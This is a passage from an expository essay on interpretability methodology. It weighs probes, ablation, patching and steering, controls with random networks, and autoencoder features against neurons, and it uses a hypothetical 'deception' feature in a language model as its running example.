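$$w\cdot(h+\alpha v)=w\cdot h+\alpha\,(w\cdot v)=w\cdot h$$

The reading $v\cdot h$ may rise with every lie even if changing it has no effect. If a later stage uses only ten weighted sums of a vector of 1,000 numbers, there are at least 990 independent directions in which changing the vector doesn't affect that stage. Real layers feed many later components, so directions with no effect at all are rarer, but a direction can still have a negligible effect on the behaviour in question.

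Networks can carry information they don't use because the residual stream passes along information from the input, some computations produce by-products, and some information may have been useful in an earlier round of training but not in a later one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2021 study of BERT by Elazar and colleagues, which found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's performance depended on it.

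### Ablation, steering and patching

Let $z$ be the activation of the "deception" feature and $d$ its direction. To ablate the feature, a researcher subtracts $zd$ from $h$ and lets the model continue. To steer, the researcher adds $\alpha d$, usually with a positive $\alpha$. Activation patching replaces $z$ with its value on another input. For example, the researcher could copy the feature's activation from a run on the story in which Anna falsely blames the cat for the broken vase into a run on the version in which the cat really broke it. The researcher might then measure the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether Anna lied.

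Joshi and colleagues recommend naming the exact quantity an experiment estimates, which statisticians call the estimand. The notation $do(\cdot)$ marks a value the experimenter has set, rather than one the network computed. The estimands differ as follows, where $y$ is the output.

| Method | Quantity estimated | What a clear effect supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the unit | $p(y\mid z)$ compared with $p(y)$ | The activation predicts the output | Whether changing it would matter |
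| Ablation | Average change in $y$ under $do(z:=0)$ | The output on these inputs depends on the unit | What the unit contributes |
| Steering | $p(y\mid do(h:=h+\alpha d))$ for several $\alpha$ | Adding the direction controls the output | Whether the model normally uses it |
| Patching | $p(y\mid do(z:=z'))$, with $z'$ from another input | Swapping this value can change the answer | Whether other routes have the same effect |

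Patching in one direction can change the model's answer even if patching in the other does not. If copying the lie's activation into the honest story makes the model answer "yes", the feature is enough to change the answer there. If copying the honest activation into the story with the lie makes the model answer "no", the model needed the feature to recognise the lie. Joshi and colleagues endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's (2024) recommendation to test both directions.

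Their scheme follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who separates questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. A counterfactual question is about one particular case, such as whether the model would have refused *this* request if an activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues say that ablation and patching usually cannot answer such questions without a further model of what stays fixed. That seems too strict for claims about activations alone, since anyone with the weights and the prompt can rerun the calculation with one activation changed. It is more convincing for claims about concepts, because nobody knows exactly which activations would differ if the model treated a passage as honest and everything else about its processing stayed the same.

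They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, for example when a paper said that a layer "encodes" a property that a probe had only predicted. The count depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes", so it is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

### Stimulating face cells

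The best-known test of whether the visual brain uses its cells as they are labelled concerns the face cells of the inferior temporal cortex. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, trained two monkeys to judge whether a noisy picture showed a face. Each picture appeared for 54 milliseconds, and then the monkey looked left for "face" or right for "not a face". The pictures without faces included animals seen from behind, so the monkeys could not succeed just by detecting a living thing.

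Before each test, the researchers measured how strongly the cells around the electrode preferred faces. With means $\mu_F$ and $\mu_N$ for responses to faces and other things, and variances $\sigma_F^2$ and $\sigma_N^2$, the index was

$$d'=\frac{\mu_F-\mu_N}{\sqrt{(\sigma_F^2+\sigma_N^2)/2}}$$

They called a site face-selective if $d'$ was above 1. Then, on randomly chosen trials, they passed a weak current through the electrode for 50 milliseconds. At 19 of the 31 face-selective sites, this made the monkey significantly more likely to report a face. Only one of the 55 other sites had the same effect, and its $d'$ of 0.94 was just below the cutoff. No site produced a significant shift towards "not a face".

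The effect was larger at more selective sites. Its correlation with $d'$ was 0.64 for current delivered 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, when the first visual responses reach this area, but was not significant for current delivered in the first 50 milliseconds. Stimulation also had a larger effect where the neighbouring sites preferred faces too. These comparisons make the result persuasive, because a general disturbance from the current would not depend on the cells' selectivity in this way.

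Even a weak current excites many cells at once, so the experiment supports a claim about clusters of cells, not about any single cell. The monkeys also could give only two answers, so an animal that saw something slightly more face-like than noise would have chosen "face", whatever exactly the cells represent.

Moeller, Crapse and colleagues later examined how stimulation changes what a monkey sees, in *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* (2017). Stimulating a face patch, a region rich in face cells, strongly distorted the perception of faces and did not affect the perception of many other objects. But it also altered the perception of apples, cartoon houses and even some objects that did not activate the patch at all. The patch's normal activity could hardly have had this effect on the perception of objects that do not activate it. Kumar, Mergan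 and Vogels (2022), in *It is not just the category*, likewise attribute the behavioural effects of stimulation to a complex interaction of factors.

Silencing cells avoids adding artificial activity. In *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, researchers injected the drug muscimol into one face area on one side of the brain, and the monkeys became worse at detecting faces. Injections outside the area and searches for other kinds of object served as controls. The impairment appeared even though the drug reached only one of 12 face areas and the monkeys could move their eyes freely. In *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015) suppressed clusters of face cells with light and with drugs, and showed that these cells help monkeys tell male faces from female ones. Together with the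 stimulation results, this is good evidence that the brain uses groups of these cells to process faces.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

An experiment can correctly identify a part that a system needs and still suggest the wrong label for it. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers fully understand. The chip ran early home computers and video games. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

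Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and a game stops when it needs an operation that the chip can no longer perform. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is therefore not a "Donkey Kong transistor", though the usual logic of lesion studies suggests that it might be.

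Jonas and Kording also counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. None of the five they show is directly involved in setting the brightness, and they suspect the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game.

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski objected that a brain is too unlike a chip for the comparison to be fair. Brain circuits change with learning, and when one fails, others can often compensate. But compensation would make lesion experiments less reliable, because they could miss a circuit's function as well as produce misleading labels like those from the chip experiment.

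In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues accept that intervening on a system isn't the same as understanding it, but they criticise Jonas and Kording's choice of behaviour. The simulation covered ten seconds of activity with nobody playing the game, and the experimenters tested no hypothesis about what the chip had to do. An engineer would first study the game, list the tasks it requires, such as keeping score or responding to the joystick, and then look for the parts that perform them. Jonas and Kording make a similar point, saying that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation.

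The label "Donkey Kong transistor" is weakly supported because it makes a claim about every game but rests on tests of only three. If other programs that need the same operation also fail without the transistor, the label is wrong, even though the original lesion result was right. Similarly, if ablating the "deception" feature makes a model worse at spotting lies, the researcher still has to check whether the model also gets worse at following who knows what in an honest story.

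*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) considers artificial networks as the next systems on which to test these methods. These networks resemble brains more closely than a chip does, but nobody fully understands how they work, so researchers cannot check a label against a known answer.

### Whether selective neurons matter more

Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that a neuron's selectivity for one category was a poor predictor of its importance to networks that classify images. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, they ablated neurons and compared the resulting loss of accuracy with each neuron's class selectivity index.

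Zhou and colleagues (2018) confirmed this for overall accuracy in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but found that selectivity was a good predictor of damage to accuracy on individual categories. Removing one neuron hardly affected overall accuracy but could severely reduce accuracy on a few categories. Both results can hold because a large loss in one category barely changes the average across many. Suppose a network sorts images equally divided among 1,000 categories, and ablating a neuron lowers its accuracy on monarch butterflies from 80% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.04 percentage points, which could easily be dismissed as noise. The outcome measured therefore has to match the label, so a test of a neuron labelled "monarch butterfly" should measure accuracy on monarch butterflies rather than overall accuracy.

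Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed selectivity by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised it. In a network trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and almost to zero with a drop in accuracy of about 2%. In a larger network trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in all their networks.

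These experiments show that networks can classify images well with few selective neurons. Networks trained under the penalty may have learned a different solution, though, so a network that has selective neurons may still use them. The penalty also acted on individual neurons, so the same information could have moved to directions that combine several neurons.

More recent work often intervenes on learned features or on groups of units. Wilam, for example, switched off all the carriers of a Python concept at once. The result of intervening on a group is evidence about the group, not about any one member.

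### Redundant units and unnatural values

Ablation can miss a unit that the network uses. Suppose a later layer responds to the larger of two activations, $\max(z_1,z_2)$, and both equal 5 when somebody lies. Setting either one to zero leaves the maximum at 5, so each unit looks useless. Only removing both shows that the layer depends on them. An autoencoder with 10,000 features contains almost 50 million pairs, too many to test, so researchers usually ablate groups of features that respond to similar inputs. Ablating a large group may remove much besides the concept, which makes an effect harder to interpret.

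Ablating a unit can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the concept. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 4 and 6. Setting it to zero gives later layers a value they have never received, which may spoil the output even if the unit has nothing to do with the concept. Replacing the activation with its mean, or with its value on another real input, is usually a smaller disturbance. The resulting activation vector can still be unusual, however, because the new value doesn't come from the same input as the other units' values.

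A useful check is to change the unit's activation in steps and plot the effect on the output. If the network uses the unit as evidence of deception, small increases and decreases should shift its estimate of how likely deception is in opposite directions. If any change in either direction makes the output worse, the network probably depends on the unit staying near its usual value.

### Patching and dormant pathways

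Makelov and colleagues (2023) described a less obvious problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. When a researcher patches a direction that combines several neurons, the patch can produce the expected answer through a route that the network never normally uses. A network with one input $x$ and three neurons, like the one in their simplest example, is enough to show how:

$$h=(x,\;0,\;x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3$$

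The first neuron follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were active, but it is always zero. The third alone determines the output, which equals $x$.

Now suppose a researcher patches along the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which does not involve the third neuron. The original input is 1, and the patch comes from a run in which the input was 5. Matching the reading along $v$ to that run means adding 2 to both of the first two neurons:

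$$(1,0,1)\;\longrightarrow\;(3,2,1),\qquad y=2\times2+1=5$$

The output changes from 1 to 5 because the patch activates the dormant second neuron with information from the idle first one. The same change would also occur if the direction carried the network's information about the input.

Makelov and colleagues report similar effects in real language models and call them an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues (2024) disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that the technical definition of an illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations, and they attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

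The reply weakens the claim that this test can sort good explanations from bad ones. The basic problem remains, because the patch in the small network succeeds through a connection that normally carries nothing. The risk is greatest when a program searches for the direction with the largest patching effect, because the search may find a direction that works this way. Someone who patches a direction can check whether the neurons that transmit the effect also vary on ordinary inputs. In the example, the patch sets the second neuron to 2, although that neuron is zero on every input the network could receive.

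### Steering and labels based on output

Steering the "deception" feature can make a model write about liars even if the label is wrong. The feature might just make words such as "lie" and "secret" more likely, or push the text towards crime fiction. Its direction may also overlap with another direction that causes the change. If two directions of length one have a dot product of 0.3, adding 10 along the first raises the reading along the second by 3. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat a successful steering vector as a means of control, and ask for further evidence before anyone says that the model represents the concept along that direction.

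Steering is more informative when it tests a more specific prediction. If the model uses the feature as a sign of deception, raising the feature's activation during a story in which nobody lies should make the model more likely to answer that somebody lied. Its other answers about the story should stay much the same, as Harding's conditions for use require.

A researcher can also start from a unit's effects and write the label to describe them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) proposed two ways to do this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One raises a feature's activation and lists the tokens whose probability increases most. The other skips the experiment and applies the model's output weights directly to the feature's direction $d$. If the matrix $W_U$ turns a final activation vector into a score for each token, then

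$$s=W_Ud$$

gives each token's score for that direction, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest a label. This is much cheaper than searching a large corpus for activating text, but it ignores whatever later layers would do to the direction before the output.

One study compared labels by steering with a feature and having a language model judge whether the resulting text matched the feature's label. Labels based on output described these effects better than labels based on activating inputs. Labels that combined both kinds of information best predicted, overall, what activates a feature and what the feature does. The output tokens also helped find inputs that activated some features previously thought to be dead.

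The two labels can differ and both be right. For example, a feature might fire on questions about a person's past and make the model more likely to write a date. "Questions about someone's past" would describe its input and "dates" its effect, so a good account of the feature would include both. Researchers should not use a label based on input to predict what steering will do if it gives no clue to the feature's effect.

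In earlier work, Paulo and Belrose tested labels more strictly. They replaced features' real activations with values that a language model predicted from the labels, then ran the rest of the original model. If the labels captured everything that mattered about the activations, the model's performance should hardly have changed, but the results were mostly negative. Even labels that separate active from inactive passages fairly well can therefore omit details that the rest of the network uses.

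### Matched controls in a neutrino model

These tests are cleaner on a physics model than on ordinary language, because researchers can measure the concepts involved. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies PolarBERT, which processes flashes of light recorded by IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The model summarises each event in 256 numbers. A small final network, the direction head, uses only these numbers to estimate the direction the neutrino came from. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the summaries.

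The researchers divided a million simulated events into five separate sets, one each for training the autoencoder, checking its reconstructions, finding candidate labels, validating the labels and testing whether the network used the features. One feature fired on "bright-clean" events, which have a lot of light and few of the signals most prone to noise. On held-out events, it separated these from dim, noisy ones with an AUC of 0.91. To rule out simpler explanations, the researchers then compared only events with similar properties, such as the number of light pulses, total charge and true direction. The AUC fell to 0.79 but stayed above their threshold, while most other candidates failed.

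To test for use, they removed the feature and compared the effect with 20 control removals of features that fire about equally often. If the removal has effect $T$, and the control effects have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the score is

$$\frac{T-m}{s}$$

For the direction head, a feature counted as causal only if removing it increased the error by at least 0.05 degrees and scored at least 2, and if the effect was specific to events with the concept. These rules were set before the test.

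Removing the bright-clean feature increased the error by 0.034 degrees, compared with about 0.024 degrees for control removals. Replacing the whole summary with its average changed the estimated direction by 56 degrees. Copying the feature's activation from clean events into noisy ones had no effect. The null result is unusually convincing because the head receives no other input through which the information could bypass the intervention.

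Other features could still have carried the same information, so they also removed 194 features whose activations tended to fall as events became noisier. This again made no difference in three of four separately trained autoencoders. In the fourth, it changed the output by about 10 degrees, because the group included a feature that the whole reconstruction depended on.

Setting a feature to zero can have a large effect even if the network doesn't use the feature as its label says. Another feature could be labelled "brightness" because its average activation rose with the total charge of the event. Setting it to zero increased the direction error by 15 degrees on bright, clean events, but raising it also increased the error, which was lowest at the feature's natural value. The feature was also barely better than chance at telling single events with high charge from those with low charge (AUC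 0.53). Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that the feature helps keep the summary in a form the head can use, and that the head does not use it as a measure of brightness.

Across the dataset, the direction head was most sensitive to changes along one direction, which matched none of the named features. A list of well-labelled features can therefore leave out what a network relies on most.

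They then trained a second head on the same summaries to predict $\log(1+e)$, where $e$ is the first head's error in degrees. Removing the bright-clean feature raised the prediction by 0.31 on average, which multiplies $1+e$ by about 1.36. Removing the group of 194 features raised it by 0.78, a factor of about 2.2. Both effects were far larger than those of the controls and appeared with all four autoencoders. They also had the expected sign, since a noisy event should be harder to reconstruct. Results for single features were not always as consistent across autoencoders. A feature for noisy events passed the test in one autoencoder but failed in two others, and the fourth had no equivalent.

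The second head's reliance on these features was expected, because the researchers chose a task for which an event's quality matters. This result is a positive control, showing that their tests can detect use when it exists. It also shows that the same feature can be irrelevant to one part of a system and important to another. Anyone claiming that a language model uses its "deception" feature should therefore specify which behaviour it uses the feature for.

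## Ruling out artefacts and choosing the right unit

The neutrino researchers needed control removals because removing almost any feature changes a network's output a little. The other tests need controls too, because anyone who searches enough units with a flexible enough method will find one that seems to represent a concept, even in a network that has learned nothing.

### Screening many units

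Suppose a researcher looks for a deception unit among 100,000 learned features. For each one, the researcher tests whether the activation is higher on 200 deceptive passages than on 200 honest ones, using a test that gives a false positive once in 1,000 tries. If no feature has anything to do with deception, about 100 will still pass by luck. A second, independent test on new passages would leave only 0.1 on average:

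$$100{,}000\times0.001=100,\qquad 100{,}000\times0.001^2=0.1$$

Now suppose that ten of the features track deception and that each test detects a real one 80% of the time. After one test, the researcher has, on average, eight real features and about 100 that passed by chance, so about 93% of the discoveries are false. After two tests, an average of 6.4 real features remain, with hardly any that passed by chance.

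A researcher with only one set of passages can instead require stronger evidence for each feature. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5% across 100,000 features, each feature would have to pass at a level of 0.05/100,000, or one in two million. Weaker features will then fail unless the set of passages is much larger. A second test usually takes less work, because only the hundred or so features that passed the first test need it.

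Searching also exaggerates the size of an effect. With 400 passages, the correlation between an unrelated feature and deception varies around zero with a standard error of about 0.05. Among 100,000 independent features of this kind, the highest correlation will typically be about 0.22, or 4.4 standard errors above zero. The correlation from the second set of passages is therefore the one to report.

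Neither remedy helps when both sets have the same flaw. If the deceptive passages in both sets contain dialogue and the honest ones don't, a feature that fires on quotation marks will pass every time. Only near misses, such as honest passages with dialogue, will show that the feature isn't tracking deception.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time did not correct for the number of comparisons, so it found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the name for a similar problem with neural networks, in which a researcher analyses a system that lacks the mechanism in question and still gets an explanation.

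Its main example is a copy of BERT with random weights, which cannot have learned anything about sentiment. The experiment averaged the copy's activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5% significance level. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training set better than chance.

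A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, which are individually weak. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it uses real information. Even with random weights, a word such as "awful" produces similar numbers each time, so a probe can learn which numbers go with bad reviews. That information comes from the text, and the network only passes it on. For a probe on a trained network, the same probe on a randomised copy is therefore a better baseline than chance, and only the difference between the two probes' results is evidence that the network has learned something.

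Shuffling the labels shows how often the method finds patterns in noise, as in one of Wilam's checks. Randomising a single block of layers shows whether that block contributes anything. Rotating the activations at random preserves all the information but scrambles the axes, which shows whether single neurons or coordinates are special. Several of these controls require no more than one run of the model.

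Twenty random copies can be enough to test one unit. If the real unit scores higher than its counterparts in all 20, the significance level is 1/21, or 4.8%. That calculation fails if researchers picked the unit from 100,000 because of its score. A fair comparison then uses the highest-scoring unit in each random copy, so that each copy has as many chances of a high score by luck as the real network had.

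These controls do not rule out every error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies a deeper problem, non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. If "deception" and "secrecy" both fit, more passages of the same kind cannot show which label is right, so the researcher needs different inputs or more targeted interventions. If no available test can separate the explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them, which here would mean labelling the unit "deception or secrecy".

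### Good label scores on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to learned features. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). As a further control, they fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred.

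For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features, had a language model label them, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained network and its random copies overlapped, while the control with inconsistent tokens scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random copies scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

The features themselves were different in kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

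$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ across its strongest examples. A feature that fires on a single token scores zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens scores 3 bits. In the trained models, scores increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers deal with more abstract things. In the random copies, most features fired on one token or a few, and scores changed little with depth.

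Why would a random network have describable features at all? One possible reason is that text already has a sparse structure, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage. Suppose the input vector is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of features, mostly zero, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z$$

The directions change but the list $z$ does not, so an autoencoder can still recover $z$. In toy experiments, random networks also sometimes seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

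Researchers disagree about what the result shows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts it among the method's failures. Heap and colleagues attribute it to the scores and say that autoencoders may capture much more in trained models than in random ones. They also mention, as a possible defence of the method, that a random network does carry out a simple computation, which the autoencoder may be describing faithfully.

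However, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that label scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, which fits the gap that Heap and colleagues saw in small models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the data, so the input provides less ready-made structure.

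The defence seems right about individual labels. "Fires on the word *lie*" can be a true description of a feature in a random network, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned anything about lying. The result therefore undermines the inference from a high average score to the claim that a model's features are learned concepts. It is a weaker objection to a label that has passed harder tests. A feature that fires on forged invoices and misleading silences, but not on a dictionary entry for "lie", would be very surprising in a random network. Running the same passages through a random copy of the network and checking its best feature would test this.

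### Training the autoencoder again

A learned feature also depends on the training run that produced it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on a feed-forward network in the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. They found the same problem in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several autoencoder designs.

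Autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ largest activations, even when both were equally sparse. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

A feature that appears in only one training run can still have an accurate label, because the label's precision and recall don't depend on what other autoencoders learned. But it can't support the stronger claim that the model itself treats deception as a single unit. To check this for the "deception" feature, a researcher can train the autoencoder again, find the new feature whose direction is closest to the old one, and test both on the same held-out passages. A close match is unlikely to occur by chance, since among 131,000 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions,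 the closest to a given direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.07. If there is no close match, the second autoencoder may have divided the same information among several features.

### Larger dictionaries

The number of features chosen for an autoencoder also affects the result. Enlarging its dictionary, the list of its feature directions, can cause the feature splitting that Chanin and colleagues measured. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary is a complete list of indivisible features.

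To test whether a dictionary of features is complete, Leask moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller autoencoder's performance when added, so they carried information it lacked. Others could replace existing features that behaved similarly. To test whether features are indivisible, Leask trained another autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary. Many of these directions broke down into combinations of features from a smaller dictionary.

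A small dictionary leaves out some features, and some of the features in a large dictionary are compounds of simpler ones. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for deception, while a larger one might have features for fraud, bluffing and white lies. The "white lie" direction might then be roughly the sum of directions for deception and politeness. Neither dictionary is the correct one, and Leask suggests choosing the size to suit the task. Someone who wants to catch every kind of lie might prefer the small dictionary, while someone investigating invoice fraud might prefer the large one. A claim that a model "has a deception feature" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the dictionary.

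### The case for returning to neurons

Neurons avoid both problems because they come with the network and nobody has to choose how many there are. Researchers turned away from neurons because so many seemed polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), the study that compared trained and random one-layer models, concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

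In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conclusion was a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire and had earlier helped produce some of the best-known evidence for polysemanticity while at OpenAI. The essay reinterprets that evidence and estimates how many neurons in modern language models have one main job.

A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now believes that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. This label is better than "cats and cars" because it makes new predictions. The neuron should fire on V shapes that belong to neither, such as an open book seen from the end, and should not fire on a cat whose pose hides the V. Almost any two things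 have some shape in common, so a researcher who looks for one after seeing the examples will usually find it. Until the predictions are confirmed, the new label is only a hypothesis that fits the original pictures.

Cammarata's second reinterpretation concerns a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. The original explanation was superposition, in which the network stored the car feature across neurons with other jobs and later neurons would read it out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. This is stronger evidence because it tests whether the network uses the combination as the original explanation requires. Cammarata also knows of no second published circuit of the same form.

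The essay also attributes InceptionV1's messy late layers to its design. Cammarata finds that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons become easy to interpret, up from almost none, after architectural changes that people had introduced for other reasons, with the same network size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but these did not combine unrelated things. This directly tests the superposition hypothesis, which predicts more mixing when neurons are scarce. However, the test covers only one family of image networks and by itself provides little evidence about language models.

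### The 90% estimate

From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata roughly estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

The word "pole" needs explaining. Neurons in many current language models follow a design called SwiGLU, which multiplies two readings of the input:

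$$a=\text{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, so when the first reading, $g\cdot x$, is large and positive, the gate is open and the activation takes the sign of the second reading. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream, so a negative activation pushes the model in the opposite direction. If these two signs, or poles, were independent, 90% per pole would mean that only about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and even those neurons could have a different job at each. "90% of neurons mean one thing" is therefore an overstatement, though this matters little to someone who reads the activation's sign along with its size.

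Two other choices affect the estimate more, and one is how much to count weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and about steam engines, which Cammarata counts as related. In smaller samples limited to strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

The other choice is what counts as related. Cammarata explains much apparent polysemanticity by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to new, related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Watching the neuron during training is good evidence for that history. But a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, and someone who sees only the trained neuron can usually invent one. It would help to have judges rate how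 closely two groups of examples are related, without knowing whether the groups came from the same neuron or from different ones. If the ratings were about the same in both cases, the things a neuron responds to would be no more closely related than expected by chance.

The estimate also needs the random-direction comparison that Bolukbasi and colleagues made in BERT, where annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. Feed-forward neurons have their own nonlinearity, so annotators should find patterns in them more often than in random directions, but the important question is how much more often. Cammarata presents the estimate as a rough indication and warns against relying on a single score.

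### What Goodfire's figures compare

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more precise results from a November 2026 study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on the essay. Each of its main figures depends on what the researchers compared the neurons with.

| Result | Comparison | A harder comparison |
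|---|---|---|
| Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raises the loss by 2.9% | The unmodified model | The same removal after a random rotation of the activations |
| A judge with the description predicts whether a neuron fires in a passage with 95% accuracy | Random text | Passages on the same topic that leave the neuron inactive |
| Simulated activations recover 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron | The ablated neuron and a ceiling on how much damage is restorable | A simulation based on another neuron's description |
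| Text written from the description activates the neuron more than anything in 10 billion tokens | The strongest activation in that corpus | Text written from a similar neuron's description |

The ablation result shows that the model depends mostly on strong activations, but some concentration would occur without any structure. If activations followed a bell curve, the largest 7.8% would account for about 38% of their total squared size. A random rotation makes activations more like a bell curve, so repeating the ablation after a rotation would show how much of the sparsity is specific to the neurons. Sparsity also doesn't imply that a neuron has only one function, since it could fire rarely and strongly for several unrelated reasons.

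Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. This weakens one argument for learned features, that researchers need them to get a sparse description.

The 95% figure can mislead because random text seldom resembles the passages that activate a neuron, so even a vague description can score well. For example, "the word *stop*" would score well for a neuron that fires on *stop* only after "don't" or "won't". The figure can also mislead when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on passages that activate it and on passages that don't. The judge will then predict about 51 firings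 per 1,000 passages, and only about one of them will be real.

The recovery figure tests a description more strictly. A model reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers put the predictions in place of the real values. If $L_0$ is the loss with the neuron ablated, $L_s$ the loss with simulated activations, and $L_c$ the lowest loss that restoration could reach, a score of this kind has the form

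$$\frac{L_0-L_s}{L_0-L_c}$$

A score of 73% therefore means that the simulation undid 73% of the restorable damage. If only 80% of the damage were restorable, that would be 58% of the total. The result also applies only where activations are high. Even so, it is considerably more encouraging than the mostly negative results Paulo and Belrose got when they replaced the activations of learned features with predictions from labels.

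Tigges and colleagues support the claim about jobs more directly by tracing circuits. For each neuron, they examined which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. These modes define a job by what the neuron does in the network, so they support a claim about use better than a list of similar passages does. The paper includes random directions as baselines, and the finding supports treating neurons as special units only to the extent that neurons have fewer modes than those directions.

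Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning they represent more than one thing. Their conclusion concerns a neuron's *important* firings, mostly those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Over a million tokens, that is still 30,000 firings at each end. A label such as "Colorado" will cover only a small part of them unless the text is mostly about Colorado.

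### The "John" neuron

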